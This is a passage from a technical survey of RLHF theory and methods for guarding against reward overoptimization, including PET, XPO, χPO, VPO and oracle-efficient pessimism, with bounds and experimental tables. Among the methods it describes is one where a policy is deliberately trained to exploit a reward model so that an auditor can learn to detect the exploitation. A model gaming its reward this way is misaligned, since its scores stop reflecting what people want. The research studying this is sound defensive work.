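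In PET the reward is chosen first and the policy responds to it, so the regret argument above doesn't apply. The theorem claims a bound of order (C² + 1)/√N against every best-of-n policy that the data cover. Its proof assumes that the solution r̂ also minimizes the objective when the policy π̂ is held fixed. That is true at a saddle point, but the theorem doesn't assume the conditions that guarantee one. In the two-reward example, if r̂ is (1, 0), then π̂ nearly always gives response 1, and against that policy the reward (0, 1) has a lower objective value than r̂.

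The theorem also covers only best-of-n policies, which can't move far. With n = 64, the KL divergence from the base policy is at most about 3.2, so PET's adversarial training has an implicit limit even without a KL penalty. The final step, which runs PPO on the pessimistic reward, has no such limit.

Xu and colleagues tested PET with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters compared their summaries with human ones. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. The PPO results were:

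| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | KL divergence | Win rate without KL penalty | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 9.2 | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| PET | 36.0% | 11.6 | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, PPO collapsed on the ordinary reward but not on PET's reward, even at a KL divergence far beyond what the theory covers. However, PET's best result was barely higher than that of ordinary PPO with a KL penalty, averaging 41.4% compared with 40.5% over two seeds.

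When the judge compared summaries directly, PET with PPO won 57% of the time against ordinary PPO, 62% against RPO and 51% against DPO. On IMDB, models complete film reviews with positive sentiment, and the true reward is known. PET averaged 96.1 on this task over two seeds (standard error 2.2), and DPO averaged 95.0. These results are stronger evidence that PET can replace the KL penalty than that it improves on tuned alternatives. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, the conference version, also states in its abstract that PET removes most of the reward model's bias towards long responses.

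### Other adversarial reward training

Several recent methods also train a reward model against a policy, though not all of them solve the same game. The closest is APPO, introduced in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025). The paper proves a sample-complexity bound for APPO without an explicit confidence set. On continuous control tasks, APPO performed about as well as existing methods.

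*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) changes the dataset instead of the objective. An attacker searches for responses that one reward model scores highly but on which two reward models disagree. The method labels about 1,000 of these responses as worse than ordinary responses from the supervised model, then trains a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. The max-min adversary can only choose among rewards that fit the human comparisons, whereas this method adds comparisons that no person made, and these are wrong if the unusual response is good.

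*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests adversarially trained reward models in RLHF with Llama policies of 3 and 8 billion parameters. The resulting policies drifted less from the reference model than those trained on the ordinary reward model, and a language-model judge preferred them.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to exploit a frozen reward model. A second model, the auditor, learns to detect exploitation from the reward model's internal representations. Later RLHF training lowers the reward for responses that the auditor flags. An auditor trained in one domain also helped suppress exploits in others.

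In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), the reward designer moves first, as in PET, but looks for the reward that gives users the most utility after a KL-regularized policy responds to it.

When developers keep collecting labels, the policy can also influence the reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) studies failures in which the policy steers the parameters of a reward model retrained at every iteration. In the offline game, the comparisons are fixed, so the policy can affect which reward the adversary chooses but not how well each reward fits the data.

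## Reductions to likelihood and regression oracles

The guarantee for alternating updates assumes that the reward player finds an exact minimum in every round. An oracle is a subroutine that is assumed to solve a given problem. An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it makes at most polynomially many calls to an oracle for a standard learning problem and does at most polynomial additional work. The number of calls may grow with the dataset and the required accuracy, but not with the number of possible responses.

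The definition separates the computation that pessimism adds from the computation needed to train neural networks. Training a network can be NP-hard in the worst case, but developers do it routinely. If a pessimistic method needs only a hundred ordinary training runs, it is practical wherever ordinary training works.

| Oracle | Problem |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Minimize ℓ(r) |
| Likelihood with a linear reward term | Minimize ℓ(r) + α·(average of r over the policy's responses − its average over the baseline's) |
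| Squared-loss regression | Minimize the squared gap between predicted and observed scores |
| KL-regularized policy optimization | Maximize J(r,π) for a fixed r |

Likelihood and regression oracles are realistic for neural networks, and a slightly imperfect fit matters little. A policy optimization oracle is less realistic because PPO isn't guaranteed to come near the best policy. The linear term changes the problem, even though it looks harmless.

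### What the linear term does to the labels

Let y be a response from the policy, y′ one from the baseline, and z = r(x,y) − r(x,y′). The Bradley–Terry loss satisfies

−log σ(−z) = −log σ(z) + z.

Adding a·z to the loss therefore has the same effect as turning a of y's wins over y′ into losses. In the earlier three-response example, changing 231 labels this way leaves response 1 with as many losses as wins against response 2, so the learner starts to return to the baseline above α = 231.

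Changing labels works only while the data contains wins of y over y′ to turn into losses. If y never beat y′, the win receives a negative weight, and the training loss can fall until r(x,y) reaches its lower limit. This is usually the case, because a language model's new responses almost never occur in the logged data.

The changed labels also may not resemble the choices of any reward in the class. In the MAX-CUT construction, maximum likelihood on the real comparisons is trivial because all weights fit equally well, but one oracle call with the artificial comparison "A beats B" finds the largest cut. So an oracle that accepts arbitrary labels can be NP-hard to implement even when ordinary reward training is easy.

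### Optimal value inside the loss

RPO and offline VPO each need only one call to an oracle that minimizes ℓ(r) + αJ*(r). Minimizing this directly over r is not a standard problem, because each gradient step requires samples from the best policy for the current r. Rewriting the objective in terms of the policy turns it into the DPO loss plus an SFT loss. Both are likelihood losses with positive weights, and their sum is convex for softmax policies whose logits are linear in fixed features.

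The pessimistic version therefore counts as a standard oracle if DPO training does. But the reduction exchanges the maximum and minimum before calling the oracle, and this exchange can fail for a nonconvex class. Even a perfect oracle would then solve a different problem from the original max-min problem.

The optimistic sign makes the sum nonconvex even for linear features. A hardness result discussed below largely settles the separate question of whether the sum can be minimized efficiently.

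### Pessimism with a single call

*Oracle-Efficient Pessimism* (Wang, Krishnamurthy and Slivkins, 2023) shows that pessimism can be implemented with a single call to a classification oracle when the data contain numerical costs instead of comparisons. In its setting, a logging policy μ with known probabilities took action aᵢ in context xᵢ, and the learner saw the cost cᵢ of that action, between 0 and 1. The learner estimates the average cost of another policy π by multiplying each cᵢ by π(aᵢ|xᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ) and taking the mean. The estimate is unbiased, but its variance is high if π favors actions that μ rarely took.

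Swaminathan and Joachims proposed in 2015 to add a multiple of the estimate's standard error, using the empirical Bernstein inequality. A standard error is a square root computed over the whole dataset, so it doesn't split into one term per example, and ordinary classification algorithms can't minimize it. Wang and colleagues replace it with a quantity they call the pseudo-loss:

P(π) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σ_a π(a|xᵢ)/μ(a|xᵢ).

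The expected pseudo-loss is an upper bound on the variance of a single weighted cost. For any b > 0 and L = log(|Π|/δ), where |Π| is the number of policies in the class,

√(P(π)·L/N) ≤ b·P(π) + L/(4bN).

The last term is the same for every policy, so the learner can drop it and minimize the estimated cost plus b·P(π). This objective is linear in the policy's probabilities, so minimizing it is a cost-sensitive classification problem, in which every action in every example has a known cost. Here action a costs b/μ(a|xᵢ), and the logged action costs an additional cᵢ/μ(aᵢ|xᵢ). If μ takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, b = 0.02 adds about 0.022 to the cost of A and 0.2 to the cost of B.

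With the best choice of b, the learned policy's expected cost exceeds that of any policy π in the class by at most about √(P(π)·L/N), plus a term of order 1/N. The leading term depends only on the coverage of π, while the 1/N term depends on the worst coverage in the class. The theorem doesn't require a correct model of the costs, whereas FREEHAND requires a reward class that contains r*.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on four classification datasets of a million examples each, which they turned into bandit problems under 24 sets of conditions. Compared with the same learner without pessimism, the pseudo-loss improved performance by a median of 11.7% and helped in 99.5% of cases. The empirical Bernstein penalty improved performance by a median of 19.1% where it applied, but its implementation was about ten times slower and couldn't use policies based on linear regression. When each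 penalty used its best configuration, the pseudo-loss performed better in 26% of cases.

The reduction doesn't carry over to language models. When π equals the logging policy μ, every ratio is one, so the pseudo-loss equals the number of actions. This is harmless with 10 actions, but with 10^470 possible responses, this penalty for matching the logging policy would overwhelm any difference in cost. Relative pessimism doesn't penalize staying at the baseline. The weighting also needs a score for each response, which comparisons don't provide.

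### How many calls the iterative methods make

With comparison data, SPAC makes one call per round to the oracle with a linear reward term, so T policies take T − 1 calls. In the previous section's example, an optimization error of 0.1 takes 12,500 rounds and even an error of 0.5 takes 500, whereas Ji and colleagues ran three rounds.

"Self-Play with Adversarial Critic" describes SPAC as the first offline preference method that is both provable and scalable to general function classes. SPAC makes polynomially many oracle calls, but the claim depends on treating the critic's problem as a standard one. Each round of the practical version makes one call to a solver for DPO with an extra log-ratio term.

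Ren and Xie's algorithm, OPAC, needs a stronger oracle. In each round it fits a reward r and a value function f together by minimizing the sum of three terms: the policy's estimated advantage over the logged actions, a penalty for poor fit to the labels, and a penalty for inconsistency between f and r. The inconsistency penalty is the squared error of f's one-step predictions minus the lowest squared error that any function in the class achieves. Subtracting this minimum corrects for randomness in the transitions, but it gives each oracle call a min-max problem to solve, because subtracting a minimum is the same as adding a maximum. Text generation has no random transitions, so a version for language models could leave out this correction.

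Ren and Xie also prove lower bounds that hold whatever oracle the learner uses. Suppose each trajectory has H steps and one numerical label whose expected value is the total reward. Even with deterministic transitions, two actions and good per-step coverage, every learner's worst-case expected loss is at least of order H²/√n for n trajectories. This lower bound matches OPAC's upper bound for numerical labels.

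A rough calculation explains the rate. If the label's noise is of order H, the learner can estimate each step's reward to within about H/√n, and errors at H steps add up to H²/√n. With a separate label for each step and noise of order 1, the total would be only H/√n. For general problems, Ren and Xie cite a lower bound of order H³/ε² trajectories for a loss of ε with per-step labels, compared with H⁴/ε² with trajectory labels. That comparison alone proves a gap only where some method with per-step labels achieves H³/ε².

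In the earlier bound for comparisons, the preference model's constants depend on the range of the total reward, which grows with H, so the bound may grow faster than H² as trajectories get longer.

Learning is much harder if a trajectory succeeds only when every step does. Ren and Xie construct problems in which any offline learner with n labeled trajectories of H steps has a worst-case expected loss of at least (1 − n·2^(1−H))/4, although the data cover each step of the best policy well. With 20 steps and 100,000 trajectories, this bound is still about 0.20, on a scale where the maximum loss is 1. Almost every trajectory fails, and the label doesn't show which step caused the failure.

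### Optimism with one extra term

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, reduce online exploration to a modified DPO loss. Their method, XPO, draws one response from the current policy and another, ỹ, from the reference policy in each round, and an annotator compares them. The next policy minimizes

ℓ_DPO(π) + α′ · Σᵢ log π(ỹᵢ|xᵢ)

over all the data so far, with α′ > 0. The extra term lowers the probability of reference responses, as in online VPO with the reference policy as baseline. But VPO compares two responses from the current policy, and its regret bound contains a factor exp(B/β) that XPO's bound avoids.

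An exact formula for the policy's loss shows why the choice of pairs matters. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward r*, and let h = β log(π/π_ref) be the implicit reward of π. Then

J*(r*) − J(r*,π) = β·E_ref[log π − log π*] + ( E_π[h − r*] − E_ref[h − r*] ).

Substituting r* = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z verifies it. XPO's extra term keeps the first expectation small. The bracket is the error in the reward gap between a response from the current policy and one from the reference policy, the kind of pair XPO's annotators compare. VPO has to infer this error from other pairs.

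Small errors on past pairs must imply small errors on the next policy's pairs. Xie and colleagues ensure this with a coverability condition. The coverability coefficient C_cov is the smallest number for which some distribution ν satisfies π(y|x) ≤ C_cov·ν(y|x) for every policy π in the class and every response y. The learner doesn't need to know ν. For a single prompt, C_cov equals the sum over responses of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response. It is 1 if all policies are identical, and at most M if there are M policies. For the class of all possible policies it equals the number of responses, so the condition is useful only when the policies overlap.

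Suppose the policy class contains π*, total rewards lie between 0 and R, and |log(π/π_ref)| never exceeds V_max/β. After T rounds, the best policy found is then within order

(V_max + R) · exp(2R) · √(C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ)/T)

of π*, up to a further factor of log T. The factor exp(2R) comes from the Bradley–Terry model, like κ in FREEHAND's bound. To select the best policy, the learner needs validation data. In a small experiment, XPO matched other online variants of DPO with significantly fewer comparisons.

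Optimism based on a general confidence set has no comparable reduction. It searches over policies and all models that fit the data for the pair with the highest value, which is a constrained problem that is neither convex nor differentiable. Xie and colleagues can avoid this problem because text generation is deterministic, so the formula connecting reward and log-probability holds for each response separately. Their loss still isn't convex unless β is large. For log-linear policies with a suitable α′, it approaches the general objective as β goes to zero.

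A more powerful oracle can also improve the rate. For preferences that no single reward describes, Nan and colleagues give a basic method that avoids min-max oracles and a variant that uses additional oracles to reduce regret to order log T.

### The computational cost of rare responses

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that XPO's loss can be computationally hard to minimize. They consider softmax policies that are linear in d features, and count both the reward labels and the responses the learner samples from a model.

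Their hardness theorem concerns algorithms that explore only with policies from this class. It assumes the randomized exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that even randomized algorithms need exponential time for certain logic problems. Under this assumption, no such algorithm can both use a number of labels polynomial in d, 1/β and the accuracy and run in polynomial time, even if the time may grow polynomially in exp(1/β). In the proof's construction, responses correspond to clauses of a logical formula. A policy almost always gives an uninformative response unless its parameters satisfy many of the clauses, so finding a useful policy requires nearly solving the formula.

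The theorem covers any method that trains a policy in the class by minimizing a loss and then samples from that policy. XPO is such a method and needs few labels, so no efficient implementation of it works for every problem of this kind. VPO explores in the same way, but its bound on the number of labels is exponential in 1/β, so the theorem doesn't settle whether its loss is hard to minimize.

Foster and colleagues avoid the obstacle with the SpannerSampling algorithm, which explores with policies outside the class. It first draws many pairs of responses from the base model and requests a label only when a pair's feature difference lies in a direction that earlier labeled pairs cover poorly. The number of labeled pairs is limited by d, regardless of how many responses it draws. In each later round, it fits a reward by least squares, sets the estimated reward gap to zero wherever the features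 are still poorly covered, and uses rejection sampling from the base model to produce responses that score well.

Let C_ref be the largest ratio between the probability the best policy assigns to a response and the probability the base model assigns to it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, SpannerSampling needs N = R²d²/(β·min(ε,β)) labels and C_ref·R²N²/β² sampled responses to reach an error of ε. With R = 1, d = 10 and β = ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 labels and C_ref × 10¹⁰ samples, so a polynomial-time algorithm can still be far from practical. After training, generating each response from the learned policy also takes about C_ref samples from the base model.

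The dependence on C_ref is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues show this by constructing a problem with one good response that the base model rarely gives. When rewards span a range of 1 and there are enough features, a learner that doesn't label a sizeable share of all responses must draw at least on the order of min(C_ref, exp(1/(2β))) samples. With optimism, the number of labels needed no longer depends on how well the base model covers good responses, but the computing time still does.

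If the best policy is also a softmax policy at every token, with separate linear weights for each position, a token-by-token version depends instead on the largest ratio for a single token. That ratio can be exponentially smaller, as in the earlier 20-step example. Foster and colleagues regard this version as a proof of concept because its other polynomial factors are much larger.

### Random draws instead of confidence sets

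In online learning, noise can replace an explicit confidence set. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023) studies tasks where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. In each round, the algorithm fits the reward by maximum likelihood, adds Gaussian noise to its weights and plans as if the noisy reward were true. It also adds noise to the estimated future values. In any direction u, the standard deviation of the reward noise is proportional to ‖u‖_{Σ⁻¹}, where Σ is the covariance of the compared trajectories' feature differences. Pessimistic MLE uses the same kind of norm for its penalty.

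The noise makes planning tractable because a noisy weight vector gives every step an ordinary reward, which dynamic programming can optimize. Dynamic programming can't optimize a confidence width, because the width depends on the norm of a whole trajectory's summed features, which doesn't split into per-step terms. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and has sublinear regret. Earlier methods with such regret bounds were intractable even with few states and actions, because they had to maintain a set of candidate policies that could be exponentially large.

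The algorithm also uses random draws to decide when to request a label. It requests a comparison only if two independently drawn reward functions differ enough, on average, in the gap they assign between the two trajectories. It compares a trajectory from the current policy with one from the previous policy, since two from the same policy become nearly identical as the policy becomes more deterministic.

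For nonlinear rewards, Wu and Sun use Thompson sampling, which draws a reward and a transition model from their posterior distributions and follows the best policy for that draw. The oracle must compute a posterior over neural networks. Practitioners only approximate this posterior, for example by training networks on random resamples of the data.

Randomization works for online learning because an occasional optimistic draw is enough to make the learner try an uncertain action. In offline learning, a single Gaussian draw puts a given policy's value above its estimate half the time, so it can't replace the worst case over the confidence set.

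### Oracle costs compared

The table lists rates for the gap to the target or best policy and omits constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the reward range. N is the number of offline examples, n is the number of trajectories and T is the number of rounds.

| Method | Oracle | Calls | Coverage condition | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Exact max-min solver | 1 | Target policy | 1/√N |
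| RPO | DPO loss plus SFT loss | 1 | Target policy, if the minimax exchange is valid | 1/√N |
| Pseudo-loss | Cost-sensitive classification | 1 | Target policy for the leading term, whole class for the rest | 1/√N |
| SPAC | Likelihood with a linear reward term | T − 1 | Best policy | 1/√N + 1/√T |
| OPAC | Joint fit of reward and value function | At least n | Best policy, at each step | H²/√n |
| XPO | DPO loss with an optimistic term | 1 per round | Coverability of the policy class | 1/√T |
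| SpannerSampling | Least squares and samples from the base model | 1 regression per exploration round; samples grow with C_ref | Only for computing time | 1/(β × number of labels), for errors below β |
| Wu and Sun, linear | Likelihood and least squares | 1 + H per round | None beyond linear rewards and transitions | Sublinear regret |
| Wu and Sun, nonlinear | Posterior over rewards and transitions | 2 per round | Limits on how often new data can surprise the model | Bound on regret averaged over the prior |

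## Which guarantees survive the relaxations

FREEHAND's guarantee requires the data to cover only the target policy and holds for any reward class that contains r*. The loss shrinks as 1/√N and grows linearly with the coverage coefficient C. However, nobody has a practical way to compute the policy FREEHAND defines. The table compares the relaxations on these points and counts ordinary network training as computable. The last row is χ²-preference optimization (χPO), a variant of DPO by Huang and colleagues that uses no confidence set.

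| Method | Coverage of the target is enough | Rate 1/√N | Linear in coverage | General reward class | Computable policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pessimistic MLE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, fixed features | Yes |
| Ensembles, last-layer sets | Only if some reward in the set doesn't overrate the learned policy | Not established | Not established | No, most rewards are left out | Yes |
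| Penalized max-min | Yes | Yes | If α is tuned to C | Yes | No |
| RPO, offline VPO | If the class is convex | If the class is convex | If α is tuned to C | No | Yes |
| SPAC | Yes | Yes, plus 1/√T | If the weight is tuned | Yes | Only with an exact reward step |
| χPO | Yes | Yes | If β is tuned | Yes | Yes |

A fixed likelihood penalty loses only the linear dependence on coverage, because the best weight depends on an unknown coverage coefficient. RPO and offline VPO make the policy computable by exchanging max and min, which restricts the reward class. SPAC avoids that restriction but still has to find the worst reward in every round.

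### The extra constant in VPO's offline theorem

The theorem that Cen and colleagues prove for offline VPO looks weaker than its row in the table. Like their online theorem, it assumes linear rewards with d known features and weight vectors of length at most B. For α = √N, it bounds J*(r*) − J(r*,π̂) by a constant times

( C₁ · ‖m(π*)‖_{A⁻¹} + C₂ ) / √N,

where

C₁ = e^B · (√(d + log(1/δ)) + κ_D) + B and C₂ = e^B · κ_D² + B·κ_D + 1.

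As before, m(π) is a policy's mean feature, and A = S + I/N is the data covariance plus a small multiple of the identity. The norm of m(π*) measures coverage of the best policy, as a single-policy guarantee should. The constant κ_D, which is unrelated to κ, is

κ_D = ‖m(π̂) − m(π_base)‖_{A⁻¹}.

κ_D depends on the learned policy π̂, so the theorem gives no guarantee in advance unless something else limits κ_D. Cen and colleagues bound it by 4/(λ_min + 1/N), where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of S. This eigenvalue is close to zero whenever the comparisons rarely test some direction, even one unrelated to the best policy. The sharper bound 2/√(λ_min + 1/N) also holds, but if the comparisons never test some direction, it still allows κ_D to reach 2√N, and the term e^B·κ_D²/√N then grows with the dataset. As stated, the theorem requires the data to cover every direction.

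This requirement comes from the proof, not the method. For linear rewards and the same baseline, offline VPO and RPO solve the same problem, and the bound of Liu and colleagues has no term that depends on π̂.

The proof splits VPO's loss into two parts: how much r̂ underrates π*, and how much it overrates π̂. For the second part, r̂ minimizes ℓ(r) + αJ(r,π̂), so

J(r̂,π̂) − J(r*,π̂) ≤ (ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r̂))/α.

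The published proof reverses the two likelihood terms, so it has to bound how much worse r̂ fits than the MLE. This step produces κ_D². With the correct sign, the step is unnecessary because r* fits only slightly worse than the MLE.

κ_D also appears in the first part, because the proof bounds the distance from r̂ to r* by going through the MLE. Keeping the likelihood difference avoids this. Let e = θ̂ − θ*, let P = ‖m(π*) − m(π_base)‖_{A⁻¹}, and let G be the A⁻¹ norm of the slope of ℓ at θ*, which is of order √(N(d + log(1/δ))). As in the section on linear rewards, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss. The loss is then at most

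P·‖e‖_A + ( G·‖e‖_A − (γN/2)·‖e‖²_A + 2γB² )/α.

Completing the square and setting α = √N gives a bound of order

( P² + d + log(1/δ) )/(γ√N) + γB²/√N.

Offline VPO's bound for linear rewards contains neither κ_D nor λ_min, so it is a single-policy guarantee. Like RPO's bound, it contains the square of the coverage term.

The method also tends to keep κ_D small. Suppose the learner centers the features so that the baseline's mean is zero, and the solution isn't at the edge of the permitted weights. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

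α · ( m(π̂) − m(π_base) ) = Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)·zᵢ,

where pᵢ is the fitted probability of the observed choice in comparison i and zᵢ is its feature difference. This is the linear version of the earlier rule that a few comparisons can change a response's probability only slightly. Suppose one comparison in 10,000 tests some feature, and its two responses differ only in that feature, by one unit. With α = 100, the policy can differ from the baseline by at most 0.01 in that feature, which contributes at most about 0.7 to κ_D. The eigenvalue bound in the theorem would be at least 20,000.

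### Pessimism through a stronger penalty

RPO and offline VPO still need a convex reward class for this argument. Huang and colleagues remove the requirement by changing how the method penalizes distance from the reference policy. They measure coverage by

C_χ(π) = E_π[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ],

which equals 1 plus twice the χ²-divergence of π from π_ref, as they define it. If D is the root-mean-square error in reward gaps on pairs from the reference policy, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the average error between a response from π and one from π_ref is at most D·√C_χ(π). A penalty of β·C_χ(π) can therefore cancel the error in the learned policy's value, since

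D·√C_χ(π̂) − β·C_χ(π̂) ≤ D²/(4β), however far π̂ has moved.

For a target policy, the reward error and the penalty together add at most D·√C_χ + β·C_χ to the loss. With the best β, the total loss is of order D·√C_χ, so the only policy whose coverage matters is the target.

A KL penalty is too weak to do this. Suppose a policy moves half its probability to a response that the reference policy gives once in 2,000 draws. The data contain very little information about such a response, yet the KL divergence is only about 3.1, while C_χ is about 500. C_χ grows in proportion to the response's rarity, whereas the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of that rarity.

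To turn this into a training loss, Huang and colleagues need a formula for the reward in terms of its best policy, as in DPO. The χ² penalty alone doesn't provide one, because its best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero. They therefore add a KL penalty, which keeps all the probabilities positive. Under the combined penalty,

r(x,y) = β·φ( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x, with φ(z) = z + log z.

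The last term cancels in comparisons, and the χPO loss is

−Σᵢ log σ( clip[ β·φ(π(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁺|xᵢ)) − β·φ(π(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)/π_ref(yᵢ⁻|xᵢ)) ] ),

where clip limits the gap to between −2r_max and 2r_max. Without the clipping and the extra z in φ, this is DPO.

The theorem holds for all target policies at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap in true reward is at most of order

V·e^(2r_max)·√(C_χ·log(|Π|/δ)/N) + β·C_χ + V²·e^(4r_max)·log(|Π|/δ)/(β·N),

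where |Π| is the number of policies in the class and V bounds the implicit reward gaps that they can produce. The reference policy must have generated both responses in every comparison, and the class must contain the best policy for r* under the combined penalty. Neither the policy class nor the reward class has to be convex.

If the learner tunes β to one target, only the first term remains, up to a constant. If the learner doesn't know C_χ and sets β proportional to 1/√N, the bound scales with C_χ instead of √C_χ, much as it does for RPO. When the policies come from a reward class, Huang and colleagues prove that a single β achieves the √C_χ rate for every target, but they don't know how to find that β from data.

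They also argue that DPO with an SFT term is not enough to prevent overoptimization without convexity. Their evidence is the earlier counterexample, in which the method can pick a false reward. If it does, with 1,000 comparisons and β = 0.05, it gives a worthless rare response 96% of the time on one prompt. If χPO picks the same false reward, it gives that response only 0.5% of the time, and its average reward is 0.497, compared with 0.5 for the safe response. Under the combined penalty, the best policy gives a response at most 1 + r_max/β times its reference probability, which is 21 times here. Under a KL penalty alone, the limit is e^(r_max/β) times, or about 485 million.

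The counterexample rules out a general single-policy guarantee at the usual rate, but it doesn't show that an SFT term fails on ordinary datasets. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that it doesn't prove the loss persists with unlimited data when β is at least 1/(2 log N), where N is the number of comparisons. However, a penalty that large slows learning severely, because β can't fall to 0.01 until N reaches about 5 × 10²¹.

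Unlike FREEHAND's C, C_χ does not account for how the reward class generalizes to unseen responses, so it is infinite for a target whose responses never occur in the data. It can also be large for long responses. If the average probability ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 tokens, independently of the earlier tokens, C_χ is about 14,000, although the KL divergence is at most 9.5. Best-of-n sampling is a more manageable target. It multiplies no response's probability by more than n, so C_χ is at most n.

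The single-policy guarantee also requires that a single reward describe the preferences. Without this assumption, Huang and colleagues construct two problems in which the data cover a best policy well, with a probability ratio of at most 2. For any algorithm and dataset size, some other policy beats the learned one with an average probability of at least 53% in at least one of the problems. An iterative version of χPO works under the stronger condition that, for every policy, the data cover a nearly optimal response to it.

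### When a KL penalty is enough

A KL penalty can suffice without explicit pessimism if β stays fixed and the goal is the KL-regularized value itself. J*(r) is a convex function of the reward, and its slope at r̂ gives the probabilities of the policy π_r̂. The loss from using π_r̂ is the difference between J*(r*) and the tangent at r̂, so it depends on the square of the reward error. The policies that determine the curvature give no response more than e^(r_max/β) times its reference probability. It follows that

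J*(r*) − J(r*,π_r̂) ≤ e^(r_max/β)·D²/(4β).

If the reference policy generated the comparisons, the MLE over M reward functions satisfies D² ≤ 2κ²·log(M/δ)/N by the earlier likelihood argument. Ordinary RLHF's bound then shrinks as 1/N, faster than FREEHAND's, for any reward class that contains r*.

The exponential factor limits how useful this guarantee is. For rewards between 0 and 1, a million functions, δ = 0.05 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.01 at β = 1 and 0.05 at β = 0.5, but about 800 at β = 0.1. The bound on average true reward also includes β times the target's KL divergence from the reference policy. With β = 0.5 and a divergence of 5, this term is 2.5, which exceeds the entire reward range. The KL penalty replaces pessimism only when the goal includes staying close to the reference policy or the target is already close to it.

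### Dependence on the reward range

All the offline bounds contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 5, this factor is κ ≈ 150 for FREEHAND and about 22,000 for RPO and χPO, and χPO's is also multiplied by V. Some of this comes from loose analysis. χPO clips reward gaps at 2r_max, although true gaps never exceed r_max. Clipping at r_max would replace e^(2r_max) with κ.

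The factor e^B in VPO's offline theorem is too small. Rewards between −B and B can differ by 2B, so the curvature of the likelihood can be as small as about e^(−2B). The proof takes its curvature bound from the lemma by Zhu and colleagues, which has the same mistake in the exponent. VPO's online theorem correctly uses e^(2B).

Huang and colleagues call the exponential dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, which is true if annotators compare only very good responses with very bad ones. With N comparisons of two responses whose rewards differ by g, the standard error of the estimated gap is about √((2 + e^g + e^(−g))/N), or about 1.5 for a gap of 10 and 10,000 comparisons.

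Intermediate responses make the same gap much easier to measure. Suppose three such responses divide the gap of 10 into four steps of 2.5, and each step gets a quarter of the comparisons. The standard error of the estimated total gap falls to about 0.15. With enough intermediate responses, the number of comparisons needed grows roughly with the square of the range instead of exponentially.

An online learner can choose to compare responses of similar quality, so better exploration could plausibly avoid the exponential factor. The 2025 work on preference-based exploration described earlier pursues this. An offline learner must use the pairs it has, so its guarantee should depend on whether they include such comparisons, a factor that a bound based only on the reward range does not include.

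### The effect of imperfect optimization

The theorems for RPO and offline VPO assume that training finds the exact minimum. When the minimax exchange is valid, one can work out what an imperfect solution costs. Suppose training stops with an average loss ε above the minimum. Let π̂ be the exact max-min policy and π̃ the trained one. The KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave in the policy, which gives

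E[KL(π̂ ‖ π̃)] ≤ ε/(ηβ),

where η = α/N, as before. By Pinsker's inequality, the two policies' average rewards differ by at most r_max·√(ε/(2ηβ)).

With RPO's η = 0.005 and, for example, β = 0.1, an average loss 0.001 above its minimum allows a reward difference of r_max, so the guarantee is vacuous. To limit the difference to a tenth of r_max, the average loss must be within 0.00001 of its minimum. The trained policy may be much better than this bound suggests, but a small training error isn't enough to extend the theorem to it.

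χPO depends less on exact training because its loss is only a likelihood. If the average loss is ε too high, the term 2·log(M/δ) in the likelihood argument becomes 2·log(M/δ) + Nε. With 60,000 comparisons, a million functions and ε = 0.001, it rises from 34 to 94, which increases the bound on the reward error D by about 70%. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version that first fits a reward and then trains the policy with a χ² penalty. An error in the second stage adds directly to the bound, so a method such as PPO can replace exact optimization.

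### Theorems for one algorithm, experiments with another

Even with perfect optimization, the theorems wouldn't fully cover the language models in the experiments.

| Method | What the theorem covers | What the developers trained |
|---|---|---|
| RPO | Exact max-min policy, or min-max with a suitable reward class | Neural policies on the DPO plus SFT loss |
| Offline VPO | Linear rewards with fixed features | Neural language models |
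| SPAC | Mixture of policies from all rounds, bounded rewards | Individual policies on a smoothed loss |
| PET | Best-of-n policies | PPO without a KL penalty, as well as best-of-n |
| χPO | φ(z) = z + log z, with clipped reward gaps | Mostly a weaker penalty, with clipped probability ratios |

Huang and colleagues changed χPO because large probability ratios made training unstable. They replaced z in φ with z^a, gave log z an adjustable weight, and clipped log z to between −88 and 20. In five of the six reported settings, a appears to be 1/4. They say their proof extends to such penalties with a slower rate, but don't write out that analysis.

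A 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on TL;DR. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those in the supervised fine-tuning dataset for 512 prompts. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
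| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

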